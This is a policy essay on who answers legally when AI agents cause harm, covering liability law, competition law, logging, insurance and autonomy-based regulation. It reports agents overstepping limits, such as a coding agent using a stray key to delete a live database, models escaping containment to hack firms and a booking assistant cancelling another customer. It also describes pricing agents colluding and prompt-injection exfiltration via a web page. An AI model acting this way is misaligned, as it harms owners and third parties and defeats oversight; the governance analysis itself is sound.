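Even a perfect log wouldn't show who deserves blame. In a 2004 article, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. People are normally responsible for a machine if they know roughly what it will do and can control it. If the machine changes its behaviour in use, its maker and operator lose some of that knowledge and control, and blaming the machine itself makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that they will do some harm for which nobody can justly be blamed.

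The *problem of many hands* is older and doesn't depend on unpredictable machines. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980 when writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible, even if each knew what they were doing. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s, since many people and companies usually contribute to a piece of software.

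Both problems can occur in one incident. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it had a problem with a password or key. It found a key to the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the agent, and somebody had left a powerful key where the agent could find it. Probably none of them expected this deletion.

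A common reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to release the agent. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap isn't inevitable, because people decide whether to accept machines that nobody answers for. A man who lets an untrained dog off its lead in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even if he couldn't predict which one. Similarly, a company that gives an unpredictable agent access to live data is answerable for taking that risk, even if it didn't expect the exact result. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

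This reply is convincing for one company and its own agents but weaker for the three sellers. Each firm may have tested its agent carefully and limited it to 40 units, which the market could easily absorb. The harm came from the combined sales, which no firm chose. How much blame a firm deserves depends on what it could have known about the others. Since the flash crash, a trading firm should expect other programs to sell into the same market. But a driver whose agent reserves three repair slots after a hailstorm has no idea that thousands of other agents are doing the same.

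Everyone involved in a serious harm can therefore be only slightly to blame, or not at all. The victim doesn't necessarily have to bear the loss, because the law often makes people pay for harm that wasn't their fault.

### Where each legal route stops

Commentators agree that the law is unsettled. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question wide open in June. Stan's *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (2026) found no clear answer in August, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of containment and hacked other companies. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) calls for changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. In December, Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) still found essential gaps, especially for model developers.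 Existing law covers some cases, but each legal route has limits.

*Negligence* makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A claim can succeed against a firm that let its agent trade without any limit, but it fails if every firm was careful or if a court applies the but-for test to the three sellers. English and American courts are also reluctant to award damages between strangers for purely financial losses, the main kind of loss in a market crash.

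*A principal's liability for its agent* avoids the first of these problems, because an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit at work even if the employer was careful. But the rule assumes that the agent is a person who can do wrong, and the American Law Institute's summary of agency law treats a computer program as its user's tool. Courts can still hold the user directly responsible, as a Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada and its chatbot. Neither approach helps much with the three sellers, since selling 40 units isn't wrongful in itself, and no firm is the principal of the other firms' agents.

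*Product liability* doesn't require anyone to have been careless. The EU's revised directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and leaves older ones under the rules of 1985. It treats software as a product, including AI, and makes the manufacturer liable if a defect causes harm. Three of its provisions suit groups of agents well:

- A court judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning, and the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it.
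- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.
- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any of them.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use for work. The driver can claim if two delivery robots confuse each other and run into her car, but not if two software agents confuse each other and the insurer refuses her €1,800, because that loss is purely financial. The investors in the broken market can't claim either. It is also doubtful whether a rival's trading agent counts as something people "use with" their own. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the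 proposal.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants therefore can't use Matthias's gap as a legal defence. Cursor, for example, couldn't escape a Californian lawsuit just by showing that its agent had chosen the deletion itself. But the law expressly preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Each of the three firms could still argue that the market would have collapsed without it. California's courts ask whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which usually includes the but-for test. They make an exception for independent causes that would each have been enough alone, but it wouldn't apply here because 40 units alone wouldn't have caused the collapse.

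### Competition law and the missing agreement

Competition law has a different gap. In the United States, the main ban on price-fixing requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. EU law requires an agreement or at least a "concerted practice", meaning some contact between the companies that replaces competition with cooperation. If two garages' agents learn from public prices not to undercut each other, as pricing agents did in the experiments on collusion, customers pay more, but the garages have not broken either law because they made no agreement and had no such contact.

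Regulators can more easily bring a case when competitors use the same software. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024, alleging that landlords gave it confidential data about their rents and that it used this data to help them avoid competing. In November 2025 the two sides proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents, would use such data to train its models only if it was at least a year old, and would accept a monitor. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine.

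The settlement deals with one source of the problem, the pooled confidential data. It doesn't establish that landlords who follow the same software have an agreement with each other, because no court decided that question. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit ruled in a case about Las Vegas hotels that licensing the same pricing software did not by itself restrain competition.

California tried to narrow the gap with AB 325, also in force since January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, and coercing someone to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

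If the two garages buy the same pricing agent and it reads rivals' prices, the agent probably counts as a common pricing algorithm. A customer would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. If each garage has its own software, the law doesn't apply. Extending the law much further would be hard, because a garage that matches its neighbour's price is often competing, and banning the outcome would require a court to decide what the price should have been.

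### Identifiers and shared logs

Some remedies work even when no single agent is to blame. Chan and colleagues proposed three in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024): identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. For example, if the driver's agent has to show an identifier when it contacts the insurer, the insurer can trace many identical demands to the agent's owner.

Financial regulators already require records that can help trace an outcome to the algorithms involved. European rules require trading firms to record which algorithm generated an order, and the fastest traders must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time. After the 2010 flash crash, which took American regulators nearly five months to explain in full, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a combined record of orders across all of them.

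Chen and colleagues' results suggest that agents' logs should include what each agent received as well as what it sent. Such logs will contain trade secrets and private details such as the driver's medical letters, so pooling them in one place would be unwise. Each owner could keep its own log and file a digital fingerprint of it in a shared register. The fingerprint would expose any later changes to the log. A court could then order the owners to produce their logs for the relevant few minutes.

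Logs make it much easier to work out what happened, but for the three sellers, even a perfect log would only confirm that each agent sold 40 units.

### Joint liability

Joint liability lets the victim claim the whole loss from any of the parties that caused it, and those parties then divide the cost among themselves. Suppose the collapse costs an investor €90,000. The investor can collect it all from one of the three firms, which can then claim €30,000 from each of the other two. If one firm is bankrupt, the remaining two bear €45,000 each, whereas without joint liability the investor would get only €60,000. The drawback is that a rich firm with a small part in the harm may have to pay for everyone.

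Courts have extended the idea to cases where victims couldn't prove who harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man, who couldn't tell whose shot hit him. California's highest court required each hunter to prove that the shot wasn't his. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman couldn't tell which company had made the drug that injured her, and the same court allowed her to claim from the manufacturers according to their market shares. A court could similarly divide losses among agents' owners by trading volume. But the defendants in both cases had allegedly done something wrong, and the three firms may not have.

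Joint liability also affects how firms behave, but the effect depends on the test for causation. Under the but-for test, a firm has no reason to sell less as long as the others sell 40 units each, because it will never be liable. The NESS test, counting each agent's sales as a whole, gives each firm a reason to sell less. A firm that cut its sales to 30 would owe nothing, because 30 + 40 is only 70, which the market can absorb. Even so, no firm can keep total sales within what the market can absorb on its own, because the other two would still sell 80 if it sold nothing.

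### Duties on whoever runs the market

The exchange, however, can save it. The exchange sees all the orders and can stop accepting them at 70 units or limit each agent to 23. It doesn't need to know what any agent was trying to do or which of them would be to blame. The operator of a platform where garages' and insurers' agents negotiate could similarly limit how many repair slots each agent can hold.

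The law would usually have to create this duty first. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that English and American law rarely makes people liable for failing to prevent a harm, except in special cases, such as when they have undertaken to prevent it. A clear duty would simplify the lawsuit, because a court would only have to decide whether the exchange had a working limit and used it, rather than compare three firms' contributions.

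Several proposals go beyond a simple limit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in a companion to their experiment with fines, want published rules on who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry a cost, and how the system records and reviews evidence. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) proposes supervising markets where agents negotiate over the use of books, music and other works. It combines legal rules, technical controls and market-wide oversight so that someone can intervene before or after a failure spreads.

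A market operator has a conflict of interest, since an exchange that earns a fee on each trade loses money whenever it pauses trading. A regulator would therefore have to check the limits. Many agents also deal with each other by email or through ordinary websites, where there is no market operator to take on the duty.

### Insurance pools

An insurance pool can cover the harm that remains. In the UK, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, and motor insurers fund it through a levy. A pool for agents could work similarly. If agents handle 10 million repair negotiations a year and the losses that nobody can trace to a particular agent come to €2 million, a levy of 20 cents per negotiation would cover them. The driver would get her money without proving which agent had failed.

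Britain also has a useful model for cases where someone can eventually trace the cause. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a self-driving car first pays the victim of an accident, then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to wait for the companies to settle their dispute about causation.

A pool funded by a flat levy gives careless owners no reason to improve, because they pay the same as careful ones. Insurance also works best when losses are independent, but thousands of agents built on one model can fail on the same day. Insurers are already wary, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A pool could charge by the number of actions an agent takes. It could also charge more for agents that run on a widely used model, but only if owners have to disclose which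 model they use.

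## Should rules depend on the type of agent?

A regulator could set light duties for task-specific agents, heavier ones for workflow agents and the heaviest for agents that carry out their own decisions or work in groups. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States don't do this.

### What existing laws sort by

The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by intended use. A small program that helps price life insurance counts as high-risk, while an agent that pays ten thousand car repair bills a day does not. No duty begins at a particular level of autonomy, although the Act's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and human oversight of a high-risk system must match the system's level. The European Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and tools when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The Commission's draft guidelines of May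 2026 mention agentic systems but still classify them by use.

California's SB 53 bases its rules on the developer and the model. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. An insurer that buys a claims agent has no duties under these laws, and the model's developer has the same duties whether customers use the model to label photographs or to move money. SB 53 requires large developers to plan for a model that commits a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, but only for catastrophes with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that wrongly refused claims of €1,800 each from 10,000 drivers would cause €18 million in losses, well below that threshold.

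Article 22 of the GDPR, which is older than all of these, is the closest thing to a rule for one of the four types. It limits decisions that software makes alone, so it applies to much of what a decision-execution agent does to people.

### Official advice that grades agents

Governments have gone further in their advice. In January 2026 Singapore launched a framework for companies that use agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) called it the first of its kind. Compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law points out. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies.

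The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's "action-space", meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how freely it can decide what to do. It then lists factors that make a mistake more harmful or more likely. Here is how they might apply to an agent that checks repair invoices and pays those it accepts, up to €2,000 each:

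| Factor | Affects | The insurer's payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Harm | Low, because money leaves the account |
| Access to sensitive data | Harm | Claim files can include medical letters |
| Access to outside systems | Both | It reads garages' emails and can reach the bank |
| Scope of actions | Harm | It can pay as well as read |
| Reversibility | Harm | The bank can recall a payment within a day |
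| Autonomy | Likelihood | It chooses its own steps but has a payment limit |
| Complexity of the task | Likelihood | Comparing photographs with a bill takes some judgement |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | The insurer can't inspect the model |
| Complexity of the system | Likelihood | Low alone, higher if it joins a team of agents |

The list has no weights, so two insurers could give the same agent different grades. But it focuses on facts that an inspector can check.

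IMDA also recommends limiting an agent's powers with access controls instead of written instructions where possible. It suggests that people shouldn't give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a handler who may approve payments of up to €1,000 couldn't let the agent pay €2,000. If the approval system fails, the agent should refuse to act by default.

An agent should need human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour, and wherever a user has asked for it. IMDA gives making payments as an example of an irreversible action, so on a strict reading a handler would have to approve every €1,800 payment. But the same document describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. Voluntary guidance can let the insurer decide which payments need approval, but a law would have to specify them.

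One of IMDA's case studies grades the work instead of the agent. Dayos, a business software company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It scored each kind of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly checks a sample.
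- For about 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent finds the cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve.
- The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

This makes sense because the same software is given three levels of autonomy, depending on what could go wrong. The grading is debatable, though. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but if an intruder persuades the agent to reset a password, changing it back won't undo what the intruder has already read.

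Security agencies are more cautious. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to introduce agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. Its full guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, suggests considering other ways to deal with repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. For instance, an insurer can catch duplicate invoices with a few lines of ordinary code instead of an agent.

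The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) followed on 20 August with "Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI", a blog post of interim advice that formal guidance will replace. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that the post came after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, organisations should work out how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept before choosing controls. The NCSC wants every agent to run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what the agent can reach.

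For network access, the NCSC has four levels, which Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, sets out:

1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. It can reach only an approved list of destinations.
3. It can reach only the service that runs its model.
4. It can reach nothing outside, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

The payment agent would need level 2 if it contacted the bank itself. The insurer could move it to level 3 by having it write payment requests to a file that another program sends to the bank. That would make it much harder for an attacker to extract data, but the agent would still decide who gets paid. The levels measure network exposure, so they are a poor guide to an agent's power over money. The NCSC partly addresses this gap by telling organisations to consider what an agent can reach indirectly.

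Two other recommendations suit payments well. The NCSC suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people are around to notice a fault. It also wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately, which may mean cutting the agent's network access and its link to the model. An insurer would also have to freeze any payments already waiting at the bank.

### Certificates for autonomy

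None of this advice requires an outsider to check what a company says about its agent. Feng and colleagues, whose five levels run from the user as operator (L1) to the user as observer (L5), propose *autonomy certificates* to fill that gap. A certificate is a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. Feng and colleagues would let government agencies, nonprofits or companies issue them, as long as the issuer is a third party. It would work like this:

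1. The developer gives the certifier a working copy of the agent for private testing, together with an *autonomy case*. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher.
2. The certifier runs its own tests to see whether the agent behaves as the case describes.
3. If it does, the certifier issues a certificate for that level. If not, the developer has to change the agent or the case.
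4. A change to the agent's specification or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer then has to apply again. Minor updates may go through faster.

The certificate stays with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it, which could help in a negotiation. If the insurer's agent has an L4 certificate, a handler may still have to approve the €1,800, so the driver's agent shouldn't tell the driver to expect the money yet. Feng and colleagues also think certificates would help developers combine agents, since a team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of L5 agents might be hard to steer or debug.

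The payment agent shows a problem with giving an agent a single maximum level. It pays small invoices at L5 and handles larger ones at L4 if the insurer lets it prepare them for approval. Its certificate would have to read L5, which would omit the €2,000 limit. An L4 certificate would ban the small automatic payments, which are probably the safest thing the agent does.

A lower autonomy level does not guarantee lower risk. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that can earn money on its own with an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval, and conclude that the risks are similar. The approver can also be another AI agent, so a certificate meant to reassure the driver should state whether a person gives the approval.

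Renewal could be the biggest practical problem. If the insurer edited its agent's instructions every week and a full review took two weeks, the agent would never have a valid certificate. If minor edits took only a day to review, it would be without one for 52 days a year, unless the insurer kept the old version running during each review. The insurer would probably combine its changes into a few big updates, which would make it slower to correct mistakes.

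A certifier that competes for developers' fees would also have a reason to be lenient. Private tests help, because developers can't prepare an agent for questions they haven't seen, but someone would have to supervise the certifiers too.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

Some companies already set their own limits on agents. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that gives an agent one rating for what it can do (C1 to C5) and another for what the company lets it do (A1 to A5, which differ from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels).

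| Level | What the agent can do (C) | What it may do (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give a result when called | A bounded task when a person calls on it |
| 2 | Help people decide | Recommend, while people carry everything out |
| 3 | Plan and use tools for a task that a person defines | Act under supervision, if a person approves or the action is reversible or has safeguards |
| 4 | Plan open-ended work from a goal | Act alone within limits that people set beforehand |
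| 5 | Run whole operations and adapt | Act alone under policies that the organisation has authorised |

The company first rates the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission level it can have. A C3 agent, for example, can't go above A3. The company then asks whether the risk at a given level is acceptable, and chooses a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is still too high at A1, the company has to redesign the agent before using it.

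ExxonMobil gives at least two systems less autonomy than their capability ratings allow. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is capable of C4, but a bad repair could corrupt other data, so it runs at A3 and a supervisor approves consequential actions. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but may only advise (A2), because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. Its results are also harder to verify than those of the data system.

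These examples show that the framework is usable, but not that it prevents accidents, since Zheng and colleagues give no figures on errors and leave that evaluation for later.

The payment agent would probably be rated C3, because people define its task and it chooses the steps. It could therefore make small payments at A3, as long as the bank can recall them and a supervisor watches. If transfers were final, the insurer would need some other safeguard or a handler's approval. The agent should only recommend refusals (A2), because reversing one later may not undo the harm to the driver.

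So the agent needs two permission levels, depending on what it is about to do. Applying A3 to everything would let it refuse drivers while only loosely supervised, and applying A2 to everything would stop all its automatic payments. The framework leaves some room for this, since Zheng and colleagues expect that some of the advisory system's tasks could move up to A3 separately.

The capability ceiling makes less sense for simple software. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may have more freedom if its scope is tightly limited, but their table caps a C1 system at A1, where it works only when a person calls on it. A filter that blocks duplicate invoices would break that rule if it ran overnight on its own, although requiring a person to start it wouldn't make anyone safer.

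Their treatment of groups is more useful. In the data system, each smaller agent rates C3, but together they can find a gap, work out its cause and start the repair, so the group rates C4. An insurer that rated its invoice checker, fraud checker and payment agent separately would miss what they can do together.

### What rules by type would achieve

Heavy duties for every agent would waste a lot of effort. Suppose an insurer has 40 agents, and a regulator requires a 100-hour review of each:

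| Type | Number | Hours each under rules by type | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Workflow | 6 | 40 | 240 |
| Decision-execution | 3 | 100 | 300 |
| Multi-agent | 1 | 200 | 200 |

With these invented figures, rules by type take 890 hours instead of 4,000, and the team of agents still gets twice as much attention as before. The drug company MSD also sorts its agents, into five levels of agency, according to IMDA's case study. It sends the lowest through a quick review, the middle ones through an impact assessment, and the higher ones to its enterprise architects. Before it allows the highest levels, MSD is adding software that enforces its policies while the agents run.

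Types are also fairly easy to explain. A claims manager can answer "Does it pay people without anyone's approval?" more reliably than she can decide whether an agent's efficacy is E.3 or E.4. A company that knows its agent's category can also budget for the duties before building the agent.

The case for a separate legal category is strongest for groups of agents. Laws that focus on a single use or a single developer can easily miss harm that agents cause together, such as three trading agents that jointly disrupt a market. IMDA recommends testing agents together as well as individually, and a legal category for multi-agent systems would give someone a duty to do so.

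### Why the types make poor legal categories

One product can belong to several types, or move between levels of autonomy during a working day. Tencent's programming agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, can read files without approval but needs it to edit them or run commands. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can last for the whole project. Users can also change these defaults, so a regulator who put CodeBuddy into one class would often be wrong.

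An agent's type can also change even if nobody modifies the agent. In September, the insurer's payment software began acting on the invoice checker's recommendations without a handler. Nobody had edited the checker, so a regulator who inspected only its code would have missed the change.

Companies could exploit this. If decision-execution agents had expensive duties, an insurer could hire someone to click "approve" 400 times a day and call the agent an adviser. The regulator would have to look at how reviewers behave. IMDA recommends recording how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take, since a low override rate or very short review times may mean they are approving without thinking. If reviewers reject one recommendation in a thousand after looking at each for four seconds, the regulator could reasonably apply the duties for a decision-execution agent. A good agent would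 also have a low override rate, so the regulator should first check whether reviewers catch planted mistakes.

The most serious problem with basing rules on type is that harm also depends on the field in which an agent is used. ExxonMobil's advisory system doesn't operate the pumps, but a wrong recommendation could put people in danger. An agent that refunds €20 for late parcels carries out its own decisions but can do far less damage. Rules based only on type would put heavier duties on the refund agent.

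Heaton points out that even an agent that can only read can leak private data if it also reads text from outside and can make outbound connections. A malicious web page could contain instructions to put the data into the next web address the agent visits. The task-specific invoice checker would be exposed to this attack if its sandbox let it open links.

Agents with harmless-sounding purposes can also cause harm. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and it couldn't reverse the change. A law that exempted booking assistants as low-risk would not have covered this, but a rule against changing other people's bookings would have applied whatever the product was called.

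### Rules for single actions

The objections point towards attaching duties to actions. For the insurer's payment agent, they might look like this:

| Action | What could go wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Instructions hidden in it could cause a leak | Connect only to approved destinations |
| Pay up to €2,000 | A wrong payment, which the bank can recall for a day | Allow automatically, with a limit on the hourly total |
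| Pay more than €2,000 | A larger loss | Require a handler's approval |
| Refuse a claim | The driver may lose more than the cost of the repair | Require a handler to decide |
| Change a garage's bank details | All later payments may go to a thief | Require a phone call to the garage and a second person's approval |

The insurer wouldn't need to decide whether its agent is a workflow agent or a decision-execution agent. The payment rules would apply for as long as the agent had the payment tool, and renaming the product wouldn't change which rules applied.

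Companies can build such limits into their software. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks each action against the authorisation and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The agent sees only reference codes, not salaries or account numbers. This is one company's description of its own product, but it shows that a limit can apply to a total as well as to a single payment.

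Rules for single actions are easy to get around by splitting an action into smaller ones. An agent limited to €2,000 per payment can pay a €3,600 bill in two halves. Actions that are acceptable individually can also cause trouble in combination. The DRCF warns that users may find it difficult to follow an agent that compares offers, accepts the terms and pays almost simultaneously. A driver might be happy to let her agent do each of these things, yet want an hour to read the settlement before it becomes binding. The rules therefore need to limit totals and require pauses between some steps.

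They also need a way to deal with change. IMDA suggests that companies define what triggers a new review, such as a new model or tool, a new business setting, worse performance or a change in the law. Minor changes get a light review, and material ones, such as a new model or more autonomy, may need a full one. In the invoice checker's case, the September change would trigger a review if the insurer counted the payment software as part of the system.

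IMDA gives a refinement to the prompt as an example of a minor change. Treating it as minor is risky, because rewording the pricing agents' instructions was enough to raise prices. It would be better to run the old and new versions on the same claims and base the thoroughness of the review on how much the results differ. Mascellino reports that the NCSC also wants organisations to reassess regularly whether an agent's autonomy still fits the risk they accept, which would catch gradual changes that never trigger a review.

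Lists of actions take more work to write than four broad types, and each regulator would have to write its own, because refusing a claim for a damaged bumper and refusing surgery call for different safeguards. Regulators could still use the types to decide where to start. An insurance regulator could first ask companies which of their agents pay or refuse claims without approval, and write rules for those actions before writing any for software that sorts mail.

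Groups of agents need a separate duty, because no list of permitted actions would have stopped three firms from each selling 40 units. That duty could fall on whoever runs the market or owns the team. It should begin when agents start to affect one another, even if each would count as low-risk alone.
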